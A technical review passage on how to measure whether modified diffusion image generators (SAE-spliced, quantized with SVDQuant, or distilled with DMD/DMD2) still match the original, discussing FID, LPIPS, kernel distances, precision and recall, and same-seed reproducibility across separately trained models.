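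Tang and colleagues used the direct FID to test a remedy for the cumulative errors described earlier. They used a first-order approximation to bound the final error by a weighted sum of the errors the quantized network makes at each step on the inputs it actually receives. They therefore tuned the rounding at each step on states from a run with rounding applied at all earlier steps. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this alone reduced the FID between the models from 15.90 to 11.01 at 8 bits, and from 25.29 to 17.54 with 4-bit weights. One could train an SAE the same way, on activations from the spliced model's own trajectories.

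### When quality and similarity rank models differently

*SVDQuant* (2024) reports quality and same-seed similarity side by side. The method splits each weight matrix into a small low-rank part, which stays at 16 bits and absorbs the extreme values, and a remainder, which it rounds to 4 bits. The 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1 shrinks from 22.2 to 6.1 GiB. INT4 and NVFP4 are two 4-bit number formats, in which groups of 64 and 16 numbers respectively share a scale. These figures come from the 2025 conference version and use 5,000 prompts from each of two collections:

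| Generator and version | FID to Midjourney images | FID to photographs | LPIPS to 16-bit images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, 16-bit | 19.2 | 20.8 | – |
| SVDQuant, 8-bit | 19.2 | 20.7 | 0.120 |
| SVDQuant, NVFP4 | 19.0 | 20.5 | 0.227 |
| NF4 (4-bit weights only) | 18.9 | 20.7 | 0.257 |
| SVDQuant, INT4 | 18.3 | 20.1 | 0.258 |
| PixArt-Σ, 16-bit | 16.6 | 24.8 | – |
| SVDQuant, 8-bit | 16.3 | 24.2 | 0.109 |
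| ViDiT-Q, 8-bit | 15.7 | 23.5 | 0.137 |
| SVDQuant, NVFP4 | 16.6 | 22.9 | 0.271 |

The LPIPS column is for the prompts paired with the Midjourney images. Midjourney is an image generator, so a low FID in that column means the pictures resemble another model's output.

For FLUX.1-schnell, the order by FID to Midjourney images is the reverse of the order by LPIPS. The version that changes each image the most, by a narrow margin, has the best FID against both references, and the original has the worst or ties for it. Similarly, for PixArt-Σ, NVFP4 has the largest same-seed distance of the three compressed versions, but it matches the original's FID against Midjourney images and beats it by 1.9 against photographs. The table has no error bars, and sampling noise could account for some of the smaller differences in FID. The measures agree when compression ruins the model, as with ViDiT-Q using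 4-bit weights and activations, which has an FID of 412 and an LPIPS of 0.854.

The paired comparison almost certainly used shared noise. For 8-bit FLUX.1-dev, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel error, reaches 27 decibels, or a typical error of about 11 on a scale of 255. Unrelated images would differ by more than that.

*SVDQuant* also covers SDXL Turbo, the generator that Surkov and colleagues spliced. Quantizing it to NVFP4 gives an LPIPS of 0.231 and raises the FID to Midjourney images only from 24.3 to 24.4. The SAE splice at down.2.1 gave an LPIPS of 0.219, so quantizing nearly the whole network changed the images about as much as splicing one block. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ and the quantized model took four denoising steps instead of one. Still, the quantization result shows that a same-seed change of this size can leave FID, the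 usual quality score, almost unchanged.

### What a Fréchet distance leaves out

Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the embeddings of one set of images, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ those of the other. The Fréchet distance, in the squared form that FID and FAD use, is

$$\lVert\mu-\hat\mu\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma+\hat\Sigma-2(\Sigma\hat\Sigma)^{1/2}\big).$$

If the two covariances have the same principal axes, the trace is the sum of $(\sigma_i-\hat\sigma_i)^2$ over those axes, where $\sigma_i$ and $\hat\sigma_i$ are the standard deviations. The formula gives the squared Wasserstein distance $W_2^2$ between two Gaussians. The embeddings may not be Gaussian, in which case two different distributions can have a Fréchet distance of zero. Suppose one model's outputs have an embedding coordinate of $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, and the other model's coordinate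 follows a standard normal distribution. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet distance is 0, but the true $W_2^2$ is about 0.40.

Small samples bias the FID estimate upward. For two sets of $n$ independent draws from the same standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, the expected estimate is about $d(d+5)/(2n)$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$. With $d=100$, this is 1.05 for 5,000 draws and 0.105 for 50,000, although the true distance is 0. Image embeddings vary far more along some directions than others, so the formula does not apply to them directly, but two FIDs are still comparable only if they use the same number of images.

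Sharing seeds does not change the true distance between two distributions, but it does change the estimate, because both sets of samples then contain the same random variation. An unchanged model therefore gets an FID of exactly 0 with shared seeds, but above 0 with fresh ones. To evaluate a splice, one should compute the FID between two runs of the original model with different seeds, then the FID between the original and spliced models, also with different seeds and the same number of images. Only the amount by which the second FID exceeds the first is evidence of a change.

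The result also depends on the network that supplies the embedding. Brigante and colleagues computed FAD in three embedding spaces for the music autoencoders they compared. These are some of their results on professionally produced mixtures, with SDR for comparison:

| Autoencoder | FAD, MERT | FAD, CLAP | FAD, PANN | SDR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.205 | 0.026 | 1.438 | 4.79 |
| SAME-L | 0.265 | 0.033 | 1.277 | 9.49 |
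| Stable Audio Open | 0.510 | 0.118 | 2.477 | 5.02 |
| CoDiCodec | 0.391 | 0.130 | 11.531 | 1.84 |

SAGE performs best in the MERT and CLAP spaces, and SAME-L performs best in the PANN space. CoDiCodec has a smaller distance than Stable Audio Open in the MERT space but more than four times its distance in the PANN space. A researcher could reach almost any verdict by trying several embeddings and reporting the one that favours the splice, so it is better to choose the embedding beforehand or report several.

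### Kernel distances

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the Gaussian assumption by comparing individual outputs. It needs a kernel, a function that gives a high value to similar embeddings, such as $k(a,b)=\exp(-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. With $a,a'$ drawn from the original model and $b,b'$ from the spliced one,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(a,a')+\mathbb{E}\,k(b,b')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b).$$

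If the distributions are the same, outputs of different models are as similar on average as outputs of the same model, and the result is 0. With this kernel, the result is 0 only if the distributions are the same, apart from any differences the embedding doesn't capture. CMMD applies the method to CLIP embeddings of images, and the kernel audio distance (KAD) to embeddings of audio.

In the example with values of $-1$ and $+1$, the three averages for $\sigma=1$ are 0.568, 0.577 and 0.551, which gives an $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ of 0.044. At this width, the kernel distance therefore detects a difference that the Fréchet distance misses. With $\sigma=10$, however, the result is practically 0, because a very wide kernel responds to little except a difference between the means.

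MMD also has an unbiased estimate, which leaves out the comparison of each output with itself. If the two models share seeds, the estimate should also leave out same-seed pairs from the term that compares the two models. The remaining comparisons are all between independent draws, so a researcher can use the same images for the paired and distributional metrics without making the splice look closer to the original than it is.

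### Precision and recall

A single distance cannot distinguish between a spliced model that makes bad images and one that has stopped making some of the good ones. Precision and recall measure these faults separately. The usual procedure draws a ball around the embedding of each output from the original model, with a radius equal to the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same set. Precision is the share of spliced outputs that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the share of original outputs that fall inside at least one ball when the balls are drawn around the spliced outputs instead.

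Suppose the original model produces ten breeds of dog equally often, while the spliced model produces perfect pictures of only eight of them. Precision is then 1 and recall is 0.8. If the spliced model instead produces all ten breeds plus some dogs with five legs, recall is 1 and precision falls below 1.

Both measures detect whether a kind of output occurs, not how often. If nine tenths of the spliced model's dogs are terriers and the rest cover the other nine breeds, both can still be 1 with enough samples. Poor images may also fall inside the ball around an isolated output, which is large because the output's neighbours are distant. Two variants reduce this problem. Density counts how many balls contain each spliced output, and coverage is the share of the original's balls that contain at least one spliced output. For either pair of measures, the baseline again comes from comparing two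 runs of the original model with different seeds. In finite samples, the baseline for precision and recall will be below 1.

### Comparing images feature by feature

When the distributions differ, one would also like to know in what respect. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, compared real and generated images one feature at a time. Their SAE is a measuring instrument and is not part of any generator. They trained it, with 32,000 features, on the embeddings of DINOv2, an image network. They then took 10,000 captioned images and let four generators produce a counterpart from each caption. With $\xi_k$ the strength of feature $k$, $x$ a real image and $x'$ a generated one, they computed

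$$\delta(k)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(\mathbb{E}\,\xi_k(x')-\mathbb{E}\,\xi_k(x))\big)}.$$

A value of 0.5 means equal average strength. A feature counts as suppressed below 0.1 and exaggerated above 0.9. Bird feeders were suppressed in the generator Kandinsky, and glossy DVD discs in Stable Diffusion 1.5. When prompted directly for these objects, each model failed to produce the one it suppressed but could produce the other.

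To test a splice, one would compare the spliced model's images with the original model's instead of with real ones. This would produce a list of things the spliced model draws too rarely or too often, which FID does not provide. Bohacek and colleagues found the largest discrepancies among concepts that are rare in real images, and an SAE splice may well lose rare details first. But averages can hide such losses. If a feature has a strength of 10 in one image in a thousand and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.01. If it disappeared completely, $\delta$ would move only from 0.5 to 0.4975, unless the activations were rescaled. Comparing how often each feature is active is therefore also worthwhile. With 32,000 features, a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would also flag about 1,600 of them by chance.

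One might instead compute a Fréchet distance in the SAE's feature space. Bohacek and colleagues give a bound on how much this can alter the score. Let the rows of $A$ and $A'$ be the embeddings of two sets of images, $D$ a matrix with one row per feature and orthonormal columns, and $Z=AD^\top$ and $Z'=A'D^\top$ the transformed embeddings. Then

$$\sigma_{\min}^2\,\mathrm{FID}(A,A')\;\le\;\mathrm{FID}(Z,Z')\;\le\;\sigma_{\max}^2\,\mathrm{FID}(A,A'),$$

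where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest factors by which $D$ stretches a vector. (They take these factors from $DD^\top$, whose smallest singular value is 0 whenever there are more features than coordinates. The proof needs the singular values of $D$ itself.) A matrix with orthonormal columns preserves every length, so both factors are 1 and the two FIDs are equal. The bound is informative only for linear maps without that property.

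A real SAE encoder is not linear, so the bound does not cover its sparse codes. For example, an encoder that keeps only the larger of two coordinates maps $(1.00,\,0.99)$ to $(1.00,\,0)$ and $(0.99,\,1.00)$ to $(0,\,1.00)$. The inputs are 0.014 apart, but the codes are 1.41 apart, a hundred times farther. The encoder can also erase differences by dropping small coordinates. A distance between codes is therefore a new metric rather than a rescaled FID, and it needs its own baseline.

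### Image quality after an SAE edit: SAeUron

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) uses SAEs to remove unwanted concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and reports an FID with the SAE in place. It uses a benchmark of 50 styles and 20 objects, and a version of the model that the benchmark's creators had fine-tuned for it. One SAE handles styles and another handles objects, each at a different block. Each has 20,480 features, with 32 active per position, and the two explain about 80 and 82 per cent of the variance. To remove a concept, the method finds the features that respond specifically to it and multiplies their strengths by a negative number instead of just setting them to zero.

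*SAeUron* reports an FID of 61.43 for its edited model, compared with 54.21 to 182.01 for nine competing methods. It describes FID as a measure of overall quality but does not name the reference images, which are presumably the benchmark's own. The results table has no row for the original model or for a model with the SAE in place and nothing removed, so it does not show how much the SAE alone affects FID.

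Even with such a row, the test would not show that the features suffice, because Cywiński and Deja keep the error term. A model with nothing removed would therefore match the original however poor the reconstruction. For the same reason, their retention scores don't show that the SAE captured the remaining styles. After they removed one style, a classifier still recognized the others in 98.70 per cent of images, which shows only that the edit was selective. TIDE's FID, by contrast, came from a plain splice without the error term.

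Later work has focused on the features themselves. *SAEmnesia* (2025) trains the SAE with supervision, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training signal that separates the codes of different concepts. Both methods are meant to remove a concept while preserving everything else, so the natural reference is the original model's images for prompts that do not involve the concept.

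### Where the analogy with compression ends

The goal of compressing a generator is to get good images with less memory or compute. If INT4 gives FLUX.1-schnell a better FID than the original has, the user loses nothing, and a different model with equally good images would serve as well. Someone who splices in an SAE, however, claims that the original relies on the information in the SAE's features. An improvement then counts against the claim, as it did for the diffusion language models whose loss fell under the sparsest splices. FID to real images cannot support such a claim because it doesn't use the original's outputs, which the direct FID and the same-seed distance at least do.

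Compression also shows that a good same-seed match is not enough to support an explanation. In *SVDQuant*, 8-bit SDXL Turbo has an LPIPS of 0.100, slightly lower than that of the best splice by Surkov and colleagues, but the rounded activations are as hard to interpret as the originals. A match is evidence for an explanation only if $\hat h$ is much simpler than $h$.

In SDXL Turbo, rounding each of the 1,280 numbers at a grid position to 4 bits leaves 5,120 bits. An SAE that picks 10 of 5,120 features needs about 101 bits to identify them and 160 to store their strengths at 16-bit precision, about a twentieth as many in total. If both gave the same LPIPS, the SAE would have matched rounding with far less information, using features that people can often name. If each token in TIDE uses about 3,700 features, however, their strengths alone take some 59,000 bits, far more than 4-bit rounding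 would.

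## Distilled generators that no longer follow their teacher seed by seed

Distillation speeds up a generator by training a second network, the student, to do in one or a few steps what the original, the teacher, does in dozens. The training loss has to set a standard of fidelity, either reproducing the teacher's output for each seed or matching only the distribution of its outputs. Many people who build students have moved from the first standard to the second. Their students help show whether two generators can share internal features even when they produce different images from the same seed.

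### Two training aims

Let $T(x,z)$ be the image that the teacher makes from prompt $x$ and starting noise $z$ with a deterministic sampler, and let $G_\theta(x,z)$ be the student's image, where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights. Trajectory distillation makes the same-seed distance small:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,d\big(G_\theta(x,z),\,T(x,z)\big).$$

The simplest version stores pairs of noise and teacher image and trains the student on them. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025) puts progressive distillation, which repeatedly halves the number of sampling steps, in the same class. According to *CrossDistill* (2026), students trained along the teacher's trajectories inherit its variety, but their images can be blurred or over-smoothed. Squared error favours such blur. If the teacher maps two neighbouring seeds to a terrier and a spaniel,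 and the student is too smooth a function to separate them, a mixture of the two dogs gives the lowest error.

Distribution matching does not require the student to produce the same output as its teacher from each seed. The student may produce the terrier from a different seed, as long as terriers remain as common as before. *Teacher-Feature Drifting* (2026) describes a general shift in the field from imitating trajectories to matching distributions.

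### From DMD to DMD2

Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2023), in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation*, introduced the method known as DMD. It reduces the KL divergence of the student's distribution $q$ from a target distribution $p$, using the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)=-\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(s_p(y)-s_q(y)\big)\frac{\partial G_\theta}{\partial\theta}\Big],\qquad y=G_\theta(z).$$

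The score $s$ is the gradient of the log probability density. In training, $s_p$ moves the student's images toward probable ones, while $-s_q$ spreads them apart. The frozen teacher computes $s_p$. A second diffusion model, which keeps training on the student's latest images, computes $s_q$. Both models work on noised images because the distribution of the student's clean images may not overlap with the target distribution at all.

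This direction of the KL divergence penalizes missing outputs only mildly. Suppose the teacher draws ten breeds of dog equally often. A student that draws only eight of them, equally often, has a divergence of $\log(0.125/0.1)\approx0.22$. A student that draws all ten but also, once in a hundred images, draws something the teacher never draws has an infinite divergence. Another difficulty is that the score within one well-separated breed does not depend on how common that breed is, because multiplying a density by a constant leaves its score unchanged.

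DMD adds a regression loss, which measures the LPIPS distance between the student's and teacher's images for a stored set of noise inputs. Yin and colleagues used these pairs of noise inputs and teacher images to stabilize training and to stop the student from dropping whole kinds of image, not necessarily to reproduce the teacher's exact mapping.

Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis*, removed the regression loss and called the new method DMD2. They did this partly because the loss requires noise–image pairs, which take a lot of compute to generate. SDXL takes about five seconds to make one pair, so pairs for 12 million prompts would take about 700 days on one A100 processor, more than four times the compute of their whole training run. They also argued that the loss ties the student to the teacher's sampling paths and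 so limits the student's quality to the teacher's.

Removing the loss made training unstable, which they traced to the model that supplies $s_q$ lagging behind the changing student. Updating that model five times for every update of the student solved the problem. They then added an adversarial (GAN) loss, which trains the student to make images that a classifier can't tell from real ones. These are the results for one-step students on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, with FID measured against real images:

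| Generator | FID |
|---|---|
| DMD, both losses | 2.62 |
| DMD without distribution matching | 9.21 |
| DMD without regression, 2023 paper | 5.61 |
| DMD without regression, 2024 paper | 3.48 |
| The same, with five updates | 2.61 |
| DMD2 (adversarial loss added) | 1.51 |
| DMD2, longer training | 1.28 |
| Teacher, deterministic sampler | 2.32 |
| Teacher, stochastic sampler | 1.36 |

For one-step students of Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID on COCO fell from 11.49 with DMD to 8.35 with DMD2, slightly below the teacher's 8.59 with 50 deterministic steps.

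Dropping the pairs alone left FID practically unchanged (2.61 versus 2.62). The improvement came with the adversarial loss, which uses real images. A student with exactly the deterministic teacher's distribution would also score 2.32, so the student that scores 1.28 has a different distribution. As with quantized models, a better FID can be a sign that a model has departed from the original. The two rows for the teacher also show that its distribution depends on the sampler, so a comparison has to specify the sampler.

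The four-step version of DMD2 adds fresh noise between steps, while the deterministic teacher uses only the starting noise, so the two models can share only part of the student's seed. DMD2 still made some use of pairs of starting noise and teacher output. Its one-step student of SDXL first trained briefly on 10,000 of them to avoid image artifacts.

### Students that copy the seeds anyway

A student trained with a loss that ignores pairing can still keep the teacher's pairing. In *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?*, Li, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained one-step students with the distribution-matching loss alone, without a regression or adversarial loss. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the student still produced nearly the same digit as the teacher from the same noise.

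They measured this by comparing the same-seed distance with the smallest distance that any pairing allows:

$$\Delta=\frac{\mathbb{E}_z\lVert T(z)-G(z)\rVert^2}{\min_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim\pi}\lVert a-b\rVert^2}-1.$$

The numerator and denominator are the two sides of the coupling inequality, so $\Delta$ is 0 when no pairing puts teacher and student outputs closer together on average than the shared seed does. It was 0.037 on MNIST and 8.55 on points from a two-dimensional chessboard, where the student reproduced the pattern but rearranged which noise led to which square. These two values are not on the same scale, because Li and colleagues estimated them from 1,000 samples, and in many dimensions even the best pairing of 1,000 samples leaves the images far apart. A complete rearrangement would therefore score much lower on MNIST than on the chessboard. A comparison within MNIST is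 more informative. There, $\Delta$ fell from 1.05 to 0.037 as the teacher's own training increased from 1,024 to 8,192 iterations.

A low $\Delta$ also needs to be read alongside a second number. A student that ignored the seed and always returned the same digit would make all pairings equally good, so its $\Delta$ would be exactly 0.

Li and colleagues suggest that the student copies the teacher because it has little room to rearrange its outputs without spoiling their distribution. As support, they report that the student tended to copy more closely where the teacher's images were far from the training data, though they call the evidence mainly correlational. They saw similar copying on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels but did not test large text-to-image models. For those models, one has to measure the same-seed distance, because the training loss does not determine how closely the student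 copies.

### Good images, less variety

Gandikota and Bau compared SDXL with a four-step DMD student on five prompts. The average DreamSim distance between images generated from the same prompt was 0.337 for SDXL and 0.264 for the student. The student's FID on COCO was also worse, at 15.52 against 12.74 for SDXL.

Scores for single images can miss such a loss completely. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* gives these figures for the generator SD3-Medium and its four-step students. Diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity between DINO embeddings of images generated from the same prompt, and the preference score is a model's prediction of how much people will like an image.

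| Model | Diversity | Preference score | Aesthetic score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.269 | 0.290 | 5.33 | 32.2 |
| DMD student | 0.214 | 0.309 | 5.61 | 37.4 |
| Diversity-Preserved DMD | 0.282 | 0.281 | 5.20 | 43.3 |
| DMD student with ReSeed | 0.294 | 0.305 | 5.62 | 33.5 |

The DMD student's images score higher than the teacher's on preference and aesthetics, but they vary about 20 per cent less. FID detects a problem here, but it does not always. In the DMD2 paper, the four-step student of SDXL had almost the same FID as its teacher (19.32 against 19.36) and the same CLIP score (0.332), but its images were less varied. The average LPIPS between four images of one prompt was 0.61 for the student and 0.64 for the teacher. Recall computed separately for each prompt would be a more direct check.

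How much variety a distilled generator loses seems to depend more on the training objective than on the small number of steps. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) distilled FLUX.1-dev into the same four-step architecture on the same data, changing only the loss. Distribution-matching and adversarial losses reduced the range of outputs, while a consistency-style loss, which works along the teacher's trajectories, preserved it. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) describes the drop in variety as considerably worse in video generators.

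Much of the diversity is lost in the first step. When Gandikota and Bau let SDXL take the first step and the student take the rest, the average distance rose to 0.350 and FID improved to 10.79, both better than SDXL's own values. In SD3-Medium, starting with the teacher's trajectory and leaving the student's last three steps unchanged raised diversity to 0.312 and increased it for 98 of 100 prompts. The student's later steps could therefore still turn varied beginnings into varied images, so its narrow range was not evidence that it had lost the features needed to draw other images.

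This finding has brought paired losses back into a method designed to avoid them. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) lists Diversity-Preserved DMD among several recent attempts to repair distribution matching. Diversity-Preserved DMD trains the first step on a target derived from the teacher and uses the DMD loss only for the later steps. ReSeed keeps a finished student's weights fixed and adds small trainable biases to its first step, fitted to the point the teacher reaches from the same noise.

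Matching seed by seed preserves variety for a simple reason. Let $e(z)$ be the student's state after the first step minus the teacher's. For two independent seeds,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert e(z)-e(z')\rVert^2\;\le\;2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert e(z)\rVert^2 .$$

The left side measures the student's error in reproducing the difference between two seeds, and the right side is twice the error that ReSeed minimizes. An error common to all seeds cancels on the left. The inequality applies only to the state after the first step, and later steps could still shrink the differences.

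Applied to finished images, the same inequality shows how little a loss of variety reveals about individual seeds. DreamSim is one minus a cosine similarity, or half the squared distance between embeddings of unit length. If $D_T$ and $D_G$ are the different-seed distances of teacher and student, the average same-seed distance $S$ between them satisfies

$$S\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(\sqrt{D_T}-\sqrt{D_G}\big)^2 .$$

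With 0.337 and 0.264, this gives a minimum of only 0.002. The student might follow SDXL closely while making every image slightly closer to the average, or it might have completely changed which image each seed produces. Gandikota and Bau report no same-seed distance that would distinguish these cases.

### Controls and features that transfer

Gandikota and Bau also asked whether a student keeps the teacher's internal representations. They trained small add-ons, called low-rank adapters, that change the weights of SDXL to strengthen an attribute such as age or to introduce a style. They then applied the same adapters, without retraining, to four distilled versions of SDXL that different methods had produced. This table gives the percentage change in CLIP score after the edit, where a higher value means a stronger effect:

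| Adapter applied to | Age | Smile | Muscular | Lego | Watercolour style | Crayon style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 20.4 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 32.2 | 34.3 | 32.7 |
| DMD2 | 17.8 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 31.4 | 27.8 |
| LCM | 27.1 | 19.5 | 33.8 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 24.7 |
| Turbo | 19.0 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 30.3 | 27.5 | 29.5 |
| Lightning | 24.8 | 14.0 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 32.5 |

The average effect of the six adapters is 29.0 in SDXL and between 25.3 and 29.8 in the students. Individual effects vary more. The smile adapter is 70 per cent stronger in Turbo than in SDXL and 29 per cent weaker in Lightning. Adapters trained on students also worked in SDXL, but Gandikota and Bau show this only in example images. They leave out LCM, on which they had trouble training adapters.

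Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from SDXL Turbo's one-step process, then measured explained variance on 100 images at every step of four-step Turbo and of the SDXL base model run for 20 steps. Explained variance stayed high throughout, although they give the values only in a plot. The features also worked as edits in SDXL. Adding a "tiger texture" feature to the prediction with the prompt and subtracting it from the prediction without one gave a pirate's face that texture.

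These SAEs allow 160 active features per position, eight times the largest number used in the splice experiments, so high explained variance is easier to reach. High explained variance also does not show how SDXL's images would change if the reconstructions replaced its activations. The test would be more informative with a comparison value from a network unrelated to SDXL.

A student could produce a different image from its teacher for every seed and still have the same features. Suppose that $G(x,z)=T(x,Rz)$, where $R$ is a fixed rotation of the noise. As in the earlier rotation example, the distribution of images stays the same, and an SAE trained on one model would reconstruct the other's activations equally well. Similarly, a large same-seed distance after a splice does not show that the SAE found the wrong features. But a splice leaves the weights and the noise unchanged, so any change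 in the image still comes from the error term that the splice discards.

Having the same features does not guarantee the same distribution either. A student might use all of SDXL's feature directions but activate those for unusual poses less often. Explained variance could stay high because the SAE would still reconstruct the activations that did occur. Detecting the difference would require comparing how often each feature is active in the two models and how much its strength varies across seeds for one prompt.

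### Shared features by inheritance

A sceptic can reply that the students had little chance to develop different features. DMD copies the teacher's weights into the student before training begins, and Turbo is likewise a distilled version of SDXL. If $W$ is the teacher's weights, $\Delta W$ the change made by distillation and $\delta$ an adapter, the adapter's effect on the student's output $f$ is approximately

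$$f(W+\Delta W+\delta)-f(W+\Delta W)\approx J(W+\Delta W)\,\delta ,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives with respect to the weights. When $\Delta W$ is small, $J(W+\Delta W)$ is close to $J(W)$, and the adapter has nearly the same effect in both models. Transfer would then follow from the closeness of the weights, whatever the features are.

The claim that these students share features with their teachers is compatible with the objection, since students can share features by inheriting them. But if the objection holds, the shared features don't show that any generator with similar outputs must use similar features. One could test that wider conclusion by training a student from random weights with the same distribution-matching loss and repeating the transfer experiments.

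Transfer also doesn't establish sufficiency. An adapter that makes faces smile in both SDXL and Turbo shows that both models respond to the same change in their weights. The rest of each model still runs, so the two could draw the eyes, lighting and background by different means and still pass the test. Adding an SAE feature to intact activations has the same limitation. A stricter experiment would replace SDXL's activations with reconstructions from Turbo's SAE at every step, without the error term, and compare the results with SDXL's own images seed by seed and in distribution.

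## Separately trained diffusion models that give the same image for the same seed

Researchers have found that diffusion models trained separately, on different photographs or with different architectures, can generate almost the same image from the same noise. Two networks can therefore match closely seed by seed even when there is no particular reason to think that they share features. This is nearly the opposite of what can happen with a distilled student, which can respond to its teacher's controls while generating different images.

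### Two sets of faces, nearly the same images

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of denoisers on photographs from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. Both networks in a pair were U-nets with 7.6 million parameters, trained on sets with no photographs in common. The researchers had also removed near-duplicates (cosine similarity above 0.95).

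Kadkhodaie and colleagues varied the size of each network's training set from 1 to 100,000 images. With up to 100 images, each network reproduced its own training photographs, so the two networks produced different faces. With 1,000, the generated faces were distorted versions of training photographs. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces from the same noise, and the faces no longer resembled any in the training sets. The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the two networks' images, and between each image and its closest training photograph. As the training sets grew, the networks' images became more similar to each other and less similar to the training photographs, which rules out copying as the explanation for the match. These results are shown as histograms, without averages.

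The agreement had exceptions. In one example, two paths that started from the same noise separated about halfway through and ended at different faces.

### Which noise the models shared

The sampler in these experiments adds fresh noise at every step, and both networks received the same draws. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) tested how much sharing this noise mattered in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, running the released face models for 250 steps in 100 trials. When two runs shared the injected noise, the average cosine similarity of their images was 0.93 with the same starting noise and 0.89 with different starting noise. When the injected noise differed, the similarity was 0.02.

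The sampling algorithm suggests why the starting noise matters so little. Each step removes a share $h$ of the noise that the denoiser detects, then adds enough fresh noise that the total level falls only by a share $\beta h$. Kadkhodaie and colleagues used $h=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$. If the denoiser identified the noise perfectly, the starting noise would shrink by a factor of 0.99 per step and the total by 0.999. After 300 of about 3,000 steps, the starting noise would make up only

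$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.999}\right)^{600}\approx0.004$$

of the remaining noise variance. With such a sampler, a test of a splice that fixed only the starting noise could report near-total disagreement even for an unchanged model.

Emmerling and colleagues also replaced the injected noise in one fifth of the steps at a time. Replacing it in the middle of the process changed the final face more than replacing it in the first or last fifth. In another experiment, two networks trained on only 500 butterfly images each produced similar images when given the same injected noise. Using the same injected noise may therefore create some similarity before the networks have learned much about the distribution.

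A deterministic sampler avoids this complication. Kadkhodaie and colleagues used one in a smaller experiment, with two networks trained on separate sets of 20,000 bedroom photographs at 32 by 32 pixels. These networks also generated nearly identical images from the same starting noise.

### Different architectures and training methods

In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on the same data, CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They varied almost everything else, including the architecture (convolutional U-nets and a transformer), the training method (from scratch or by distillation) and the schedule for adding noise. The comparison used 10,000 starting noises and deterministic samplers.

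The reproducibility score is the share of seeds for which two models produce images with a similarity above 0.6, as measured by a network built to detect copied images. Among seven models, the lowest score for any pair was 0.70. A second score, the share of seeds for which the two images' pixels differ by less than 15 on average on a scale of 255, was at least 0.68 for every pair. Models with similar architectures, or with the same teacher, scored higher.

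Agreement was also common among models that take a class label as input. Zhang and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.4 for ImageNet, a larger and more varied dataset, so its scores are not comparable with those for CIFAR-10.

### Why the score fixes the image

Once it has its starting noise, an ideal deterministic sampler follows the equation

$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma}=-\sigma\,\nabla\log p(x;\sigma)=\frac{x-D(x;\sigma)}{\sigma}.$$

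Here $p(x;\sigma)$ is the distribution of images after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\nabla\log p$ is its score. The ideal denoiser $D(x;\sigma)$ returns the average of all clean images that could have led to $x$. The sampler starts at a large $\sigma$ and lowers it to zero.

Everything on the right-hand side depends only on the distribution of images and the noise level. Two networks that approximate $D$ well enough will therefore follow nearly the same path from each seed, even if their layers work differently. Yang Song and colleagues wrote in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) that, with enough data, capacity and optimization, the data distribution alone determines which noise corresponds to which image.

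Zhang and colleagues generated 50,000 images with a trained model and used them to train a new model with the same architecture. The training data did not include the noise that had produced each image. The two models still had a reproducibility score of 0.80, so the new model had largely recovered the old one's pairing of seeds with images.

The mapping has a simple form when the data are Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. If $z$ is the starting noise scaled to unit variance, the sampler returns approximately

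$$x_0=\mu+\Sigma^{1/2}z .$$

Replacing $\Sigma^{1/2}$ with $\Sigma^{1/2}R$, for any rotation $R$, would give the same distribution, but the score determines the version without a rotation. With $\mu=0$ and $\Sigma=I$, the formula gives $x_0=z$, which is the original model in the earlier rotation example. A diffusion model with the ideal score would therefore never learn the rotated model.

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, found that this formula predicts much of the agreement between real networks. They trained a U-net and a transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 faces. From the same noise, the networks produced images that resembled one another and the formula's image, which depends only on the mean and covariance of the training images. When the researchers chose training sets with different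 means or variances, the networks agreed much less.

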